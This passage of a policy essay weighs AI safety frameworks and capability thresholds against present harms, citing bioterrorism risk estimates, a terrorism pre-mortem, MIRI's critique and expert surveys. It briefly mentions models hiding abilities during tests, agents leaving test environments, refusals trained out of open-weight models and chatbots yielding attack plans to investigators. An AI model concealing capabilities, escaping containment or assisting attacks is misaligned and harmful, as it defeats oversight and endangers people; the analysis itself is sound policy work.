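*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion in damage, or roughly $8 million per death. At that value, the safeguards break even at odds of about 1 in 4,000. They are well worth the money at 1 in 100, but at 1 in 100,000 the same $1 billion could save far more people from harms that already occur.

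Nobody has measured the true probability, and the historical record provides little evidence about which of these figures is right. If the chance had been 1 in 100 every year for fifty years, there would be a 60% chance that no such attack had happened. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the absence of an attack would be almost certain. Fifty years without an attack would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of less than two.

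Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, has made one of the more careful estimates. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. His model combines the number of people who could make such a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the virus would spread, and the number of people it would kill. He took the inputs from past cases, interviews with experts and a survey of forecasters.

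Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic without further help from AI is 0.15% a year, or 2,000 expected deaths. He supposes that an AI system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan the attack. With no new safeguards, the chance rises to 1.0% a year and the expected deaths to 14,000. His 90% range for those deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000.

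These figures support the defenders' case. Even the low end of Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario, 0.15%, is about six times the break-even chance in the table. But the figures depend on how many capable people would want to cause an epidemic, and no one can count them. His central estimates imply roughly one capable attempt every twenty years. If there were only one every 2,000 years, the chance of an epidemic would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the safeguards in the table would cost more than they were worth.

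The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, addresses this uncertainty in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The forum concedes that limits on risk itself, like those in aviation, would be the most direct kind of rule, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate them. It recommends capability thresholds as a compromise that developers can use "even when risk estimates remain uncertain". Developers can test whether a model could coach a terrorist without knowing how many terrorists there will be, and can reserve the most expensive safeguards for models that could.

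That is a sensible way to act without a number if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the disaster. It does not supply the missing probability, because a test of the model measures only one of the factors Righetti multiplies. For example, a model might teach virology very well for years without any of its users wanting to start an epidemic.

American officials have acted on an unmeasured probability of this sort before. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and greatly influenced President Bush's war cabinet, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction that he might give to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Homeland Security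 Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. Over the next two decades, terrorists made only crude weapons.

The article nevertheless predicts that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists make pathogens that earlier groups could not. It finds the new warnings more believable because they come from AI executives rather than politicians, but this is unlikely to reassure critics who think the executives profit from the warnings. The article's history is most useful for showing how much the harm from acting on a mistaken fear depends on the response. A filter on a chatbot's answers would do little harm, whereas a war would do an enormous amount. When the evidence is weaker, the response should therefore be less harmful and easier to reverse.

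### Safeguards before the capability

The second argument is that biological and advanced cyber risks, in the forum's words, "may take significant resources and lead-time to address in advance of deployment". Stephen Casper, the computer scientist interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, gave examples of safeguards that a company cannot add quickly. It has to remove research on dangerous pathogens from the training data before it trains the model. Teaching the model to refuse disguised requests can then take more than a million hours of processor time, as automated attacks expose weaknesses and further training fixes them.

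The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses this need for advance warning. According to the text that METR reproduces, signatories must define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers should therefore always have time to prepare before a model reaches the next tier.

A threshold works only if the developer can tell whether a model has crossed it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available to the public, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The paper suggests that current tests may be better at flagging possible danger than at ruling it out. A threshold that depends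 on such tests will sometimes be triggered too late, unless the developer adds protection when in doubt.

Competitors can also shorten the time a threshold gives people to prepare. Casper estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stay about six months behind the best closed ones. He told the Harvard Gazette that an open model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If he is right, everyone else has about half a year after a warning at a leading company to repair software, tighten checks on DNA orders or take other precautions.

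The time gained through a threshold may go unused. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* criticized the industry in November 2026 for waiting for a disaster before acting together to prevent one, despite its promises to slow down, though it acknowledged some short delays. OpenAI's suspension of part of the work on Astra in August was one sign that a threshold can gain time within a single company, but no company's policy can make its rivals wait.

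### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. In October 2026 Casper, the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich and their co-authors published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In line with recent laws on frontier AI, they count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

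The authors ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to a cyber, chemical or biological attack on that scale. They describe two invented attacks and make nine predictions about the first real one, worded so that events could prove them wrong. This is useful because many claims in the debate fit any outcome. Casper would not name a date, but told the Harvard Gazette that there were credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, partly because researchers publish less about them than about cyberattacks.

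Casper expects the attack to come either from a closed model with poor safeguards or from an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model controls every point of access and can combine several defences:

- limit the model's dangerous abilities in the first place, largely through the choice of training data;
- train it to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones;
- monitor what users ask, what the model answers and what it does over a long task;
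- watch for users who keep asking about subjects such as biological hazards, and restrict their accounts.

He considers the full set very strong, though imperfect. A model that can help with legitimate experiments on viruses can probably help with harmful ones too, so a company that wants the least possible risk must accept a less useful product.

Open-weight models allow far fewer defences. Anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, and Casper said that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, turns up about 15,000 versions altered this way. This is a problem for defenders of thresholds, because if the danger lies mainly with open models and careless developers, the most careful companies' frameworks cover the least likely sources of an attack. It is also a reason to put thresholds into law, which can bind developers that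 would not adopt them voluntarily.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the technologies that help extremists will also strengthen the states that hunt them, though often at substantial risk to privacy and civil liberties. If so, defending against catastrophe could add to the surveillance that critics of thresholds count among present harms.

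### What other laws already cover

Defenders also say that a framework need not deal with every harm because other rules already do. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks American civil rights law whether a manager or a program made the choice. Fraud is a crime whether or not the person committing it uses a chatbot, and courts can order the manufacturer of a defective product to pay damages. AI companies also have their own usage policies and monitoring.

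The argument holds best where victims know that AI harmed them, can identify who was responsible and can afford to sue. A man arrested after a false face match may meet all three conditions, but he must still overcome the legal protections American police officers have. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn why. A pensioner who loses savings to a scammer using a cloned voice can seldom find a thief who lives abroad, let alone recover the money.

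In some areas there is little law to enforce. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, and Ramzanali and Lenhart complain that it has neglected data brokers, though this defence relies on rules of that kind. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Defenders cannot rely on other laws in these cases, but it does not follow that a company's policy on biological weapons should fill the gaps.

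Terrorism with ordinary weapons is a harder case for the defenders, because it involves the same general-purpose models that the frameworks cover. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the armed group in north-east Nigeria. They said that since 2023 the group had used leading AI systems to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and devise new tactics. One former commander explained, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

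Murder is already illegal in Nigeria, but the state cannot reliably enforce the law against Boko Haram, and the company that runs the model may be the only party able to refuse the group's requests. Juelich notes that none of these uses had yet reached the catastrophic scale that AI companies warn about, but she argues that small gains, such as help for fighters learning to arm drones, can still add up.

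Usage policies do not fill this gap reliably either. Juelich cites a Government Accountability Office report of 18 November 2026, for which congressional investigators obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings in American cities, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Heath (2026) had observed in August, in *Closing the Gap*, that governments and companies focus heavily on catastrophic categories such as CBRN when they assess AI risks. Breaking Defense (2026) published a proposal that AI companies give conventional attacks similar importance to CBRN threats and hire terrorism specialists.

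Bombings in a crowded city can kill more than 50 people, so a high severity threshold does not explain why OpenAI's categories omit conventional attacks. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be new may explain the omission, since terrorists built bombs long before chatbots existed. But a better bomb is no less harmful because bombs are familiar. The division of labour between developers and existing law is a good reason to leave hiring and lending to the law, but a weak reason to omit violence that only the developer can refuse to assist.

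### The case for a short list

The fourth argument is practical. Meta's framework says the company will concentrate on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave a similar reason for its categories, saying the company wanted to "go deep" in them and test for the worst case while watching more broadly for other dangers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies are easier to hold to account when they set standards in advance, and that without thresholds they may decide each case as it comes.

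The law can make such a list enforceable, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An official can check whether a company has kept a promise to stop at a defined capability much more easily than whether it has kept a promise to avoid harm in general.

METR's survey of twelve companies modestly supports this argument. Cohere and NVIDIA, which list discrimination as a risk but set no capability thresholds, also make weaker commitments to halt work. Cohere's policy has no conditions for halting development or deployment, and NVIDIA's has conditions for halting only development. Two companies are too few to show that covering more risks weakens a policy, and both may have written a different kind of document. But OpenAI's experience also supports the argument. Its longer list of risks includes harmful manipulation, for which it set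 no tiers even though the European code calls for them.

Even a short list of risks can have vague thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared its members' policies and found that nearly all used the same threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The companies described the required help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but none of those words has an agreed meaning, and the forum admits that developers must therefore use their own judgment. It also warns that information may not be enough to make a weapon without a laboratory and dangerous materials, and says that crossing the threshold should therefore lead mainly to further assessment or more safeguards.

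Brevity also doesn't make a promise binding. Anthropic's original pledge to pause was about as short and clear as such a promise can be, and the company dropped it when competition made it hard to keep. The tractability argument works better for a law that a regulator enforces than for a policy that the company that wrote it can amend.

Difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for some of the omissions from catastrophic-risk thresholds. Juelich reports that Anthropic's own researchers have measured how well models handle military targeting and conventional weapons, and that on some tasks the models could do what had previously required scarce, highly trained experts. A developer could turn tests like these into a threshold. But no test of a model's general ability would reliably predict false arrests from facial recognition, because they depend on what the police do with a result and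 on whose photographs they search.

### Too weak on catastrophe itself

While other critics say the frameworks neglect present harms, Collman and his co-authors at MIRI argue that they also fail to address catastrophic ones. In April 2025 they reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concluded that none offered an adequate way to manage the disasters it was supposed to prevent. Most of the five companies have since revised their policies, but the review's main objections are to the method behind them.

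A framework starts from a list of dangers its authors can foresee. Collman and colleagues compare this to crossing a minefield with a detector that finds only some of the mines. A model's abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that has passed one threshold has probably also gained abilities that nobody listed. Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the total risk it creates, including the chance that it failed to think of a danger, that its tests missed a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards will not hold. The developer would then state how much remaining risk it will accept.

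Tests are more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them. A model that passes a hacking test can hack, but one that fails may have been poorly prompted or may have hidden its ability. A score is therefore a minimum. The authors accuse several companies of treating it as a maximum, and show the difference by inserting words into the companies' policies. For instance, where Google DeepMind described protections for models "reaching" a critical level, they insert "assessed as".

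Collman and colleagues give persuasion as their example of a known gap, the same risk that Maynard used to criticise the companies' choices. Anthropic left it out of its policy, saying that it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding is not evidence of safety. Anthropic could reasonably have left persuasion out if it had shown that the risk of catastrophe was below some stated figure. Defenders of tractability seldom mention that requiring a risk to be measurable can exclude catastrophes as easily as everyday harm.

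The paper was equally critical of the promises to stop. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to continue developing a model that it still rated "high" risk after safeguards. More than a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it deleted a commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Both groups of critics want numbers and outside judgment. Khlaaf and West asked for tolerances set by the public, and the MIRI authors ask for published estimates, even if these begin as guesses, as NASA does for catastrophic failure. They disagree about what should happen next. Collman and colleagues think an honest estimate would show that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. The sceptics in Breakthrough Journal reject extinction as the standard for AI safety, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable. They want more attention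 to familiar weapons and the people who might use them.

Righetti's work shows that the estimates MIRI's authors want are possible for at least one danger, but they leave a lot of room for argument. The top of his range for expected deaths is about 250 times the bottom. A company could use the low end to defend a light safeguard, and a regulator could use the high end to defend a ban, so publishing the estimate would not settle who should decide how much of the risk to accept.

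## The case for covering both kinds of harm

Some researchers refuse to prioritize either catastrophic or present harm, for different reasons. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies AI ethics and safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument that AI threatens human extinction, but they think societies are badly prepared for disasters that AI could make worse. A third argument is that many of the same rules would reduce both kinds of harm, so nobody has to settle which matters more before writing them.

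### How ordinary harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which civilisation cannot recover. Decisive risk comes from one sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a harmless-sounding goal. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller AI harms that together weaken a society until it cannot absorb a shock. She compares it to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

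She illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040 that faces several problems, each of which looks survivable by itself. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on what is true. Criminals have linked badly secured household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, trading programs have made markets volatile, and constant surveillance has made people distrust their governments.

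Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. The unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because much of the public no longer believes them. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with trusted institutions and a steady economy might have recovered from the same blackout.

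In this story, an attack on critical infrastructure triggers the collapse, and the cyber thresholds already address such attacks. A working framework might therefore prevent this version of the catastrophe. But a war or a natural disaster could also cause a society in that condition to collapse, and no company's threshold measures how fragile a society has become.

Whether present harms build up to a catastrophe depends largely on whether people repair the damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience and needs 50 to survive a large blackout. If AI harms remove six units a year and repairs restore four, resilience falls to 50 after 25 years. If repairs restore six, it never does, however many people suffer in the meantime. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either rate. She lists as open problems how to tell when disruptions have become critical and how to calculate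 how they combine.

She also answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can spread. But the example also counts against her argument, because the pandemic disrupted almost every economy and civilisation recovered.

Her argument covers only social risks that could weaken whole systems, such as mass disinformation, rather than every present harm. A single false arrest would count only as part of a pattern large enough to destroy trust in the police. Objecting to the arrest because it harms the person arrested would require a different argument.

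Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. She models this on how financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

### Resilience without the extinction argument

In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, a category that includes advances as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people take much longer to build and adopt applications than researchers take to invent methods. They see AI as a tool people can keep under control, and recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks, as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

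Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in October 2026 in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic the previous month had prompted the chief executives of several AI companies to call for a slowdown. Commentators mostly concluded either that extinction was a real and imminent danger or that the warnings were insincere. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that the warnings were sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety.

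Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless concede a good deal to people who worry about catastrophe. They say that societies invest far too little against rare disasters, and their main example is pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1–2 per person per year in most countries, which would be roughly $8–16 billion a year worldwide. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

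Narayanan and Kapoor consider cybersecurity even worse prepared, because its specialists hardly study how failures might cascade across the internet. They find Dario Amodei of Anthropic's statement that swarms of AI agents might take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated in its wording, but think the possibility deserves study. They also worry about damage that builds up slowly, a concept they credit to Kasirzadeh. For example, chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, which speeds the decline of journalism.

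They disagree with the extinction argument about what AI adds. They call AI "an amplifier of existing systemic risks", and object to treating its effect on biological risk as a problem to solve by aligning models (training them to behave as intended). If AI makes an epidemic more likely, the natural remedy on this view is better defence against epidemics. The sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have spent much of their careers on environmental risk, similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the necessary measures are less novel than either side supposes.

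Spending on resilience is useful even if the fears about AI prove wrong, because vaccines also work against natural epidemics and repaired software also keeps out human hackers. But this approach gives only limited support to critics who want longer company frameworks, since most of the work would fall to health agencies, software maintainers and insurers. Resilience also takes time to build, and one purpose of a capability threshold is to provide that time.

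The critique's weakest point is its assumption that people will stay in control of AI. The Hugging Face break-in makes that assumption harder to accept, though it does not show that humanity is about to lose control.

### Rules that serve both ends

The practical argument doesn't depend on Kasirzadeh's scenario or on any view about superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2025) makes it herself in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, drawing in part on a review of 383 safety papers. She argues that societies can agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit even if they never agree on the probability of extinction. She wants mandatory testing against hostile inputs for any AI system used where safety or rights are at stake. She also proposes a confidential database of incidents and near misses like the one in aviation, independent bodies to audit models and check developers' claims, and public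 money for tools that smaller developers and regulators can use.

An incident-reporting rule can serve both purposes. A hospital might report that a model recommended a fatal dose and a nurse caught the mistake. A developer might report that an agent had left its test environment. The same database and many of the same investigators could handle both reports, although one concerns a single patient and the other a possible loss of control. This works only if the rule sets a low severity threshold, because a law that covered only incidents with more than 50 casualties would require neither report.

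Securing a model's weights mainly helps prevent catastrophic harm. METR found a commitment to this in 11 of the 12 company policies it compared. Doing so keeps thieves from getting dangerous models, but it doesn't help a job applicant whom an employer rejects based on the output of a biased but properly licensed model. A right to have a person review the decision would help that applicant, though it wouldn't stop a pathogen.

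Liability can deter both kinds of harm, but only up to a point. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to prevent any harm it would have to pay for, but a company cannot pay more than it has. To the owners of a company worth $10 billion, a disaster that costs $10 billion and one that costs $1 trillion are equally ruinous. Compulsory insurance would raise this limit but not remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a warning from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb.

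People with opposed forecasts about AI have agreed on some rules. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and the people behind a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence endorsed transparency from developers, independent audits and greater government capacity to track AI. This is fairly good evidence that such rules do not depend on one side's forecast. Priorities are still needed, because an auditor with 100 hours must divide them between tests for weapons and tests for discrimination.

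A more basic objection is that safeguards for today's systems may not work on a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also began modestly and became strict over decades as people learned from failures. That reply will not satisfy the MIRI authors, who fear that the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Reports of near misses address part of their concern, but only if a near miss happens before the first serious failure.

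### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at the University of Queensland and MIT asked experts to compare both kinds of risk on a single scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel included academics, policymakers, staff of government AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

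The researchers divided AI risks into 24 types, from discrimination to weapons. For each type they knew well, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

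The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the average answer.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
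| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

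The ranking partly supports both sides. Weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities came at or near the top, which supports the developers' choice of subjects. But the ranking also included concentration of power, environmental harm and inequality, which METR doesn't list as threats for any of the 12 companies. The experts evidently thought that a catastrophe could also arise through markets and institutions, without a weapon or rogue AI.

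This does not mean developers should add those three risks to their frameworks. Saeri and colleagues argue that model safeguards cannot solve problems caused by market structure, and they point to competition policy and labour protections instead. The panel's view of responsibility better supports a wider framework. For nearly all 24 risks, it held developers of general-purpose models, governments and regulators highly or primarily responsible.

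The probabilities deserve less trust than the broad ranking. The study counts either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, but at the rate Righetti used to convert deaths into money, a million deaths would equal about $8 trillion, some 80 times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe without expecting anything like a million deaths. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that each year. Unlike California's law, the definition does not appear to require that the losses come from a single incident, so ordinary fraud could in principle qualify.

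The choice of experts may also have raised the figures. Some nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, though one defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The authors say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but estimates of 2% and 20% would also meet that standard.

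If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The study warns against this calculation because the risks are probably linked. It also did not specify which policies "pragmatic" mitigation would include or ask which would work. The study is reasonable evidence that informed people worry about harms the frameworks don't cover, but it is poor evidence of how likely any of the harms are.

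### Ways to widen a framework

One way to widen a framework is to add up harm across incidents. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticised Anthropic's first policy for counting only devastation that a single model directly caused. It argued that several models that each fall below a threshold might exceed it together, and that a model might contribute to a disaster indirectly, for instance by intensifying an arms race. Anthropic has since dropped that definition, but the harm thresholds in California's law and in OpenAI's governance framework still apply to each incident separately.

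It is hard to decide who must act on a running total. Suppose criminals steal $2 billion in a year using five companies' models, $400 million with each company's. No company's share reaches $1 billion, and some of the thefts would have happened without AI. A rule would have to specify the period, divide the blame and estimate how much the models added to the losses. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but she doubts that the results would carry over well to the real world.

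Another design uses incidents as the trigger. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes NVIDIA's procedure, under which staff repeat a product's risk assessment if a hazard occurs "with high severity or frequency". A stricter version might suspend sales of a face-matching program after three confirmed false arrests. Such a trigger requires no forecast, but it works only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable for harms that a company can correct and compensate, but not for harm from a pathogen. The trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, since they must act on those they find.

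Developers could also test a system in the setting where people will use it, as Khlaaf and West want. NVIDIA asks its engineers to describe the conditions a product should operate in and the people it will affect, then build the test data from that description. For face matching, developers might test how well the system matches blurred shop footage to the police's own photographs. This method fails for general-purpose models because their uses are open-ended. NVIDIA's answer is to test such a model in one defined setting and technically restrict it to that setting, but the model then loses much of what makes a general-purpose model useful.

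NVIDIA and Cohere have gone furthest in basing their whole frameworks on how AI is used. NVIDIA rates each product from 1 to 5 on its purpose, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings determines how much oversight the product gets. Biometric identification rates a 4, so an NVIDIA face-matching product would need a detailed assessment and approval from the head of a business unit.

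The detailed assessment is less favourable to slow harms. NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A hazard that is frequent (4), permanent (2), hard to detect (1) and uniform in its pattern (1) scores 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 if it strikes instantly, because speed of onset adds 2. If it builds up gradually, speed adds only 0.5 and the score falls to 20. The formula therefore gives a lower score to the kind of gradual damage that worries Kasirzadeh. It also does not count how many people are hurt.

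Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, judges the likelihood and severity of each harm in the setting where its customers work. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, it gives the example of a manager who uses a model to summarise job applications, and rates both the likelihood and severity of a discriminatory result as high. It rates malware as potentially more severe but unlikely, because businesses usually control what their staff may do. The company notes that a public chatbot would have a different risk profile.

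*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Cohere 8%, the lowest score of the 12 companies. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Cohere's score partly reflects the study's focus on catastrophic risk, which was never the main subject of Cohere's framework.

A more serious problem is that Cohere often cannot observe the harm it is trying to prevent. Many customers run its models on their own computers, where it cannot access their data, and it relies on them to monitor the results. Cohere can test whether a model treats fictional job applicants fairly, but only the employer can check how it treated real ones. A wider framework for developers would therefore still need a matching duty on the businesses that use their models.

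## Does concern about catastrophe displace concern about present harm?

Critics of capability thresholds often claim both that the thresholds leave out present harms and that concern about catastrophe draws attention, money and law away from those harms. Evidence of neglect alone does not establish the second claim, known here as the displacement claim, because people may neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the displacement claim into steps. In one version, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and the hype would then have to distract people from harm that AI already causes. The analysis suggests a simpler order of events, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction.

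Displacement may also occur in some settings and not in others. A voter can worry about deepfakes and engineered viruses on the same day, but a laboratory's testing team has limited staff and a legislature has limited time. Evidence about voters is therefore little help in judging whether displacement occurs in laboratories or legislatures.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short opening passages, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The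 researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how significant it would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

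The table shows how many points the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, which is the important result for displacement. The p-value in brackets is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing. It is adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1–5) | Study 1: +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
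| Likelihood (scale of 1–10) | Study 2: +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (scale of 1–10) | Study 2: −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If fear of extinction crowded out other worries, these numbers should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only one of those is clearly distinguishable from zero. The sixth is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, with a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce this drop. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the headlines may have affected British people differently, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

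Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about how people divide scarce attention, because participants did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They could rate both nine out of ten, but an editor choosing a front page or a minister dividing a budget has to make trade-offs. Reading five headlines in one sitting also influences people much less than years of news coverage. The participants were members of the public recruited through an online panel, so their answers cannot show whether a legislator set aside one bill to work on another.

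*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, interprets the experiments similarly. It accepts them as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation unsettled. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

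In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did make people choose between messages about different AI concerns. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person picked the most and least compelling of four messages, 15 times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to existential risk, ranking it fourth.

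A message can rank low in such a test and still appeal to people, because the ranking only shows that they preferred the others. Still, a theme that ranks last in direct competition with jobs and children seems unlikely to displace concern about them. The middling result for weapons is also relevant because capability thresholds mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks rather than extinction.

The researchers want the public to demand rules against AI risks, including the most severe ones, and they advise campaigners to build that demand by talking about jobs and children. If campaigners take that advice, the political pressure for rules on catastrophe will come from concern about present harms. That is close to the opposite of displacement, though a critic might dislike being used in this way. The researchers also noticed that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the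 extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

News coverage in 2026 seems to fit the displacement claim better. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the break-ins by AI agents that summer produced only "a smattering of headlines", while Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the accompanying predictions of extinction drew orders of magnitude more coverage. They blame a media environment that favours existential risk over more grounded concerns.

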